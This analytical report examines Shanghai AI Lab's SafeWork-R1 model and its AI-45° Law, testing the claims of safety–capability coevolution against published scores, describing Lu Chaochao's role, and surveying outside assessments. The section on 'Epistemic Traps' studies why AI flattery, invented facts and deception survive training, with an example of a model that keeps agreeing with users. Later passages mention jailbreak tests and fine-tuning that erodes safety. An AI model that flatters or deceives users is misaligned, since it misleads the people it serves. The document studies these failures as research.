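The SafeWork-R1 report charts the model's progress during training beside a 45° line and says that the model follows the law more closely than its base model. The printed averages do not support this. Safety rose by 25.8 points and capability by 7.7, which gives a slope of about 3.4 and an angle of about 73°.

The base model scored 63.4 on safety and 61.2 on capability, which put it 2.2 points above the diagonal. SafeWork-R1 finished 20.3 points above it. If the law means staying near the diagonal, training moved the model further from it, in the direction that Sun and colleagues warn could hold back innovation.

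Raw scores are a crude way to compare safety with capability, though Sun and colleagues do something similar in their 2026 slides. The result also depends on which tests go into each average, as the next table shows.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Base model's position | SafeWork-R1's position | Angle of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four safety tests | Five general tests | 2.2 above the diagonal | 20.3 above | 73° |
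| Four safety tests | Five general tests and IF-Eval | 2.0 below | 19.3 above | 80° |
| Two value tests | Five general tests | 11.3 below | 4.0 below | 63° |

Adding a single test moves the base model to the other side of the diagonal. When scores for values replace scores for safety, SafeWork-R1 does end up closer to the diagonal, as the laboratory says. But all three paths are much steeper than 45°, because safety improved much faster than capability. That is good news for a developer worried about unsafe models, but it is a poor illustration of equal progress.

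### Did one kind of progress cause the other?

In its modest form, the claim of coevolution is that a developer can improve safety and capability in the same model without giving up much of either. Wang (2025), one of the project's core leads, comes close to this in the summary *SafeWork-R1*, arguing that the two need not be a zero-sum game if the base model is strong and the training well designed. Shanghai AI Lab also makes the more ambitious claim that progress on one helps the other, saying that its training "promotes mutual enhancement" and that safety and capability can "co-evolve synergistically".

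The results support the modest form, apart from the loss on IF-Eval. They are much weaker evidence for the ambitious form, because the team trained capability directly. Before the joint training began, the team trained the model on worked solutions to hard problems and then used reinforcement learning on general tasks, so its higher scores in mathematics and science are unsurprising.

To find out whether safety training helped general capability, the team would need to train a second copy of the base model for the same length of time on capability alone. The report doesn't include such a run. Its training chart marks intermediate versions of the model, but the main tables compare only the base model with the finished one. The finished model's general average of 68.9 could therefore mean that safety training helped or hurt. If capability training alone would have raised the average to 72,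 for example, safety training lowered it by about 3 points, but if capability training alone would have reached only 66, safety training added about 3.

The report has one useful comparison, between models trained with and without the reward for shorter reasoning. The model trained with it gave harmless responses 83.6% of the time, against 81.1% for the other, and its accuracy on values was 73.8% against 66.5%. The team applied the length reward only to general questions, so training on those seems to have helped with safety and values too. This supports the laboratory's narrower claim that efficient reasoning improves safety. It is weaker evidence about capability in general, since a shorter answer also has less room for unsafe material.

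Capability training could also have raised the safety scores. A model that is better at reading images should be better at detecting danger in them, which may partly explain the jump on SIUO. *Safetywashing* found a correlation between safety and capability scores, so some of the coevolution may also come from the tests themselves. Without separate training runs, there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from the safety rewards.

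Work on other models suggests that safety and capability are at least compatible. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards could improve reasoning without making models less safe. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues trained reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples alone. Safety improved by 40% on average, while reasoning fell by 1.1%. The drop in reasoning is small, but it counts against the idea that safety training normally raises capability.

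*SafeCap* (2026) offers better support for the ambitious claim. The study trained models that handle text and images with several rewards, then removed the rewards one at a time. Without the reward for safe direct answers, safety fell by 5.3 and 6.5 points in two of the test settings, and performance on ordinary visual tasks also fell. In that system, a safety reward seems to have made the model more useful. The laboratory could run the same test on SafeWork-R1 by repeating the joint stage without the safety and value rewards. A general average below 68.9 would mean that safety training had improved capability, and a higher one would mean that it had reduced capability.

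## What was Lu Chaochao's part, and how have outsiders assessed the work?

Lu Chaochao led the technical work on SafeWork-R1 and co-wrote the 2024 paper on the AI-45° Law. He took his doctorate at Cambridge, in a joint programme with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and by April 2025 he was "Lead of Safe AI" at the laboratory, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's biography, *Chaochao LU* (2025). His first papers, listed on the *Chaochao Lu* page of dblp, a database of computer science publications, were on face recognition. From 2018 he worked mainly on causality in machine learning.

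### Documented roles

| Work | Date | Lu's role |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper on the AI-45° Law | December 2024 | Second of four authors, with Zhou as corresponding author |
| Singapore Conference on AI | April 2025 | Panellist, according to Xinhua |
| First SafeWork-F1 risk report | July 2025 | One of 36 authors |
| SafeWork-R1 | July 2025 | Overall Technical Lead |
| R²AI | September 2025, then ICML 2026 | Fourth of five authors |

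The SafeWork-R1 report has the clearest account of who was responsible for what. Shanghai AI Lab made Lu responsible for "the technical direction and oversight of the entire effort". Zhou, as Scientific Director, handled strategy and organisation. Shao Jing and Wang Yingchun, the technical co-leads, shared the oversight with Lu and helped coordinate the teams. Below them, nine core leads each ran a major part of the project and four leads managed smaller teams. All four of the 2024 paper's authors took part, including its first author, Yang Chao, who was one of the leads.

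The credits don't list each person's work, so they don't show who designed the training stages or the verifiers. Lu's position makes him accountable for the overall design, including the use of the same safety verifier in both training and testing, but it doesn't show that he made that choice himself.

His share of the risk assessments is harder to judge. The first report lists its authors alphabetically, except that Zhou comes last, so Lu's place in the middle does not show how much he contributed. Its acknowledgements describe the report as a collaboration across departments and credit Concordia AI with the biological and chemical tests, but they do not mention Lu. The dblp list does not include the February 2026 update, but dblp last revised the list on 20 February, perhaps too early to include it.

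In Singapore, Lu joined a panel on the range of AI risks. Xinhua Silk Road reports that he and experts from several countries discussed research directions, and that he shared the law's "Security and Trustworthiness Technology System" with them. The article puts the panel in the third session, a minor discrepancy with the official programme from SCAI (2025), which has risk assessment in the second and names no panellists. Xinhua does not quote Lu or describe anyone's response, so it is unclear what he said about the law or whether the panel found it persuasive.

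The conference led to SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which was meant to identify areas of technical safety research that scientists broadly agree are important. Lu is one of its more than 80 authors, along with prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the same month as the conference, he and 12 co-authors from inside and outside China published a paper on minimum safeguards for AI systems that develop AI. Both papers show that Lu takes part in international safety work, but not that his co-authors accept the AI-45° Law.

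### Did Lu devise the Causal Ladder?

Lu's research makes him an obvious candidate. In June 2024, the month before Zhou's speech, Lu and three colleagues released *CELLO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI models understand cause and effect in images. *CELLO* sorts its 14,094 questions into discovery, association, intervention and counterfactuals. The last three are the rungs of Pearl's ladder, which the laboratory used in July to organise its safety methods. Yang and colleagues also cite *CELLO* and another of Lu's papers on causality as examples of work for the top layer.

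This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that Lu influenced the ladder. Pearl's scheme was already famous, partly through a popular book he co-wrote in 2018, and anyone at the laboratory could have borrowed it. *CELLO* also uses the rungs differently, to grade the questions a model can answer rather than the methods that make a model safe. Yang and colleagues do not say who contributed what, and they thank every member of the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI for contributions and suggestions. The public evidence on the 45° line itself points to Zhou, who presented it first.

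Lu argues on his personal website that causal models cope better than purely statistical ones when real-world data change, and that causal reasoning will be essential to AGI. This fits the ladder's ranking of causal methods above correlation, but he is writing about machine learning in general. His views on the law itself appear in papers with several authors, so they are hard to separate from Zhou's.

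### Lu's 2026 papers on why models misbehave

Lu is the fourth of seven authors on *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which offers a theory of why some bad behaviour survives training. *Epistemic Traps* argues that flattery, invented facts and deception can be rational responses to a mistaken picture of the world. Its theory adapts work by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo on agents whose possible beliefs do not include the truth.

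In the theory, an AI system takes actions, receives feedback and adopts whichever of its available beliefs best fits that feedback. Let *Q*(*a*) be the real pattern of feedback after action *a*, and *Q*(*a*; θ) the pattern that belief θ predicts. The system settles on

θ̂ = arg min E[*D*(*Q*(*a*) ‖ *Q*(*a*; θ))]

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a prediction fits the real pattern, and "arg min" denotes the belief with the smallest average misfit. The average, E, covers only the actions the system takes. The system then chooses the action that looks best under that belief, which produces more feedback of the same kind.

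An invented example shows how this can keep a model from correcting its error. Suppose users approve 70% of answers that agree with them and 80% of answers that correct their mistakes, but the model can represent only users whose two approval rates add up to 100%. A model that always agrees gets 70% approval, so it predicts that corrections would get only 30%. It therefore keeps agreeing and never collects the feedback that would expose the error, even if users begin approving 95% of corrections. A model that started out correcting users would get 80% approval and keep correcting them.

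Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what a model can believe as well as what they reward. They define a system as guaranteed safe only if every behaviour that can sustain itself in this way is acceptable. They report that experiments on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, matched the theory's predictions. The theorem linking the theory to long-run behaviour assumes a system that keeps updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so the theory applies more naturally to training, or to what a model learns within a conversation.

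The paper fits awkwardly with the laboratory's earlier work. Xu and colleagues describe safety as "a discrete phase" that switches on or off, whereas the 45° chart shows it rising gradually. Both can be right if a safety score averages many situations, each either safe or unsafe, but then a model's place on the chart would not show how close any of those situations was to switching. SafeWork-R1 also relied heavily on rewards, which Xu and colleagues consider insufficient, and four of the paper's seven authors, including Lu, had leading roles in that project.

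Xu also wrote *The Policy Cliff* (2025) alone. SafeAGI-01, a project page for this research, lists it next to *Epistemic Traps*. *The Policy Cliff* traces unstable behaviour to cases where several answers are equally good under the reward, and uses this to explain why training for one goal can make models worse at following instructions. This may explain SafeWork-R1's lower score on IF-Eval, though Xu's abstract does not mention the model.

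Two other 2026 papers co-authored by Lu bear on how to check a model like SafeWork-R1. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason, corrupting or swapping the crops to see whether the answers changed. In one type of failure, the crops had no causal effect on the answer, so the model only appeared to be examining the picture. The SafeWork-R1 report includes no such test of its "safety aha moments", though Lu's group evidently knows how to design one.

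The other paper, *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), concerns a weakness that would matter for any model with public weights. Earlier work found that further training on harmless, specialised data can substantially weaken a model's safety. The paper presents a method for finding the examples responsible. Masking the risky passages cut the success rate of attacks by 32.3% compared with earlier masking methods. If SafeWork-R1's safety is as deeply built in as the laboratory says, it should survive ordinary further training better than its base model's safety does, and anyone with enough computing power could test that.

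### Policy analysts and peer reviewers

Outside commentary deals mostly with Zhou's position on policy. Trivium China, a research firm, reported his 2026 criticism of companies that add guardrails late. The report is useful evidence of what a prominent adviser wants, but it does not assess whether the laboratory's methods work. Concordia AI knows the technical work better, but it is not an independent judge because it co-wrote the risk framework and ran some of the tests.

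The outside expert in Xinhua's article, Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said that the laboratory's "public products" could better guide the AI industry and spread its benefits. He was talking about services such as model testing and company training, not the 45° line or SafeWork-R1.

Peer review has covered only part of the work. ICML accepted the R²AI paper by Sun and colleagues for 2026 as a position paper, a category for arguments about what the field should do. Acceptance means reviewers thought the argument worth publishing, but it does not validate SafeWork-R1's scores, which appeared in the laboratory's own technical report. As of February 2026, dblp listed the 2024 paper on the law only as a preprint, whereas much of Lu's causal research had appeared at major peer-reviewed conferences.

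### Researchers and independent tests

*SDEval* used the law's 45° chart to display its results but did not test whether developers who stay near the line produce safer systems. *Safetywashing* is more of a challenge to the law because it casts doubt on whether safety benchmarks measure something separate from capability. Its criticism covers benchmarks in general and doesn't single out the laboratory.

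*Safety Tax* (2025), an outside study, found that safety training made large reasoning models worse at reasoning. In the SafeWork-R1 report, Shanghai AI Lab cites it as an example of the common view that safety and capability conflict. The laboratory responds with SafeLadder, which trains a strong base model for both together. SafeWork-R1's higher averages cannot rule out a safety tax, however, because there was no comparison run trained on capability alone.

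Independent testing could help settle such questions, but it seems scarce. Four searches for research papers and one for news coverage found no outside test of SafeWork-R1 and no published critique of the law. A wider search, especially in Chinese, might find some.

Use of the model also appears to be low. AI45Research, the account that hosts it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uploaded files for it around the end of October 2025, about three months after the technical report. In August 2026, an unofficial copy of the model card from Shanghai AI Lab showed 12 downloads in the previous month. This is weak evidence, since the figure covers only one month, more than a year after the report, when newer models had drawn attention away. The model's size is also an obstacle, because its 73 billion parameters are stored at two bytes each and the weights alone take up about 146 gigabytes, too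 much for a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

Because the weights are public, an outside team could still check many of the laboratory's claims. It could repeat the jailbreak tests with a different judge, measure how often the model attaches a warning to a harmful answer, and rerun IF-Eval. It could also check the human study's claim that SafeWork-R1 responded within one second, including thinking time, while the other models took at least three. That would be remarkably fast for a large model trained to reason before answering, and response times depend heavily on the hardware.

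Repeating the training without the safety rewards would require the laboratory's data and a great deal of computing power, as well as the weights. When the laboratory timed its training software on 512 graphics processors, using a version of the model about a tenth the size of SafeWork-R1, one training step took 1,486 seconds, or about 211 processor-hours. Few outside groups have the computing power to run many such steps on the full model, so the laboratory is in the best position to run the experiment.
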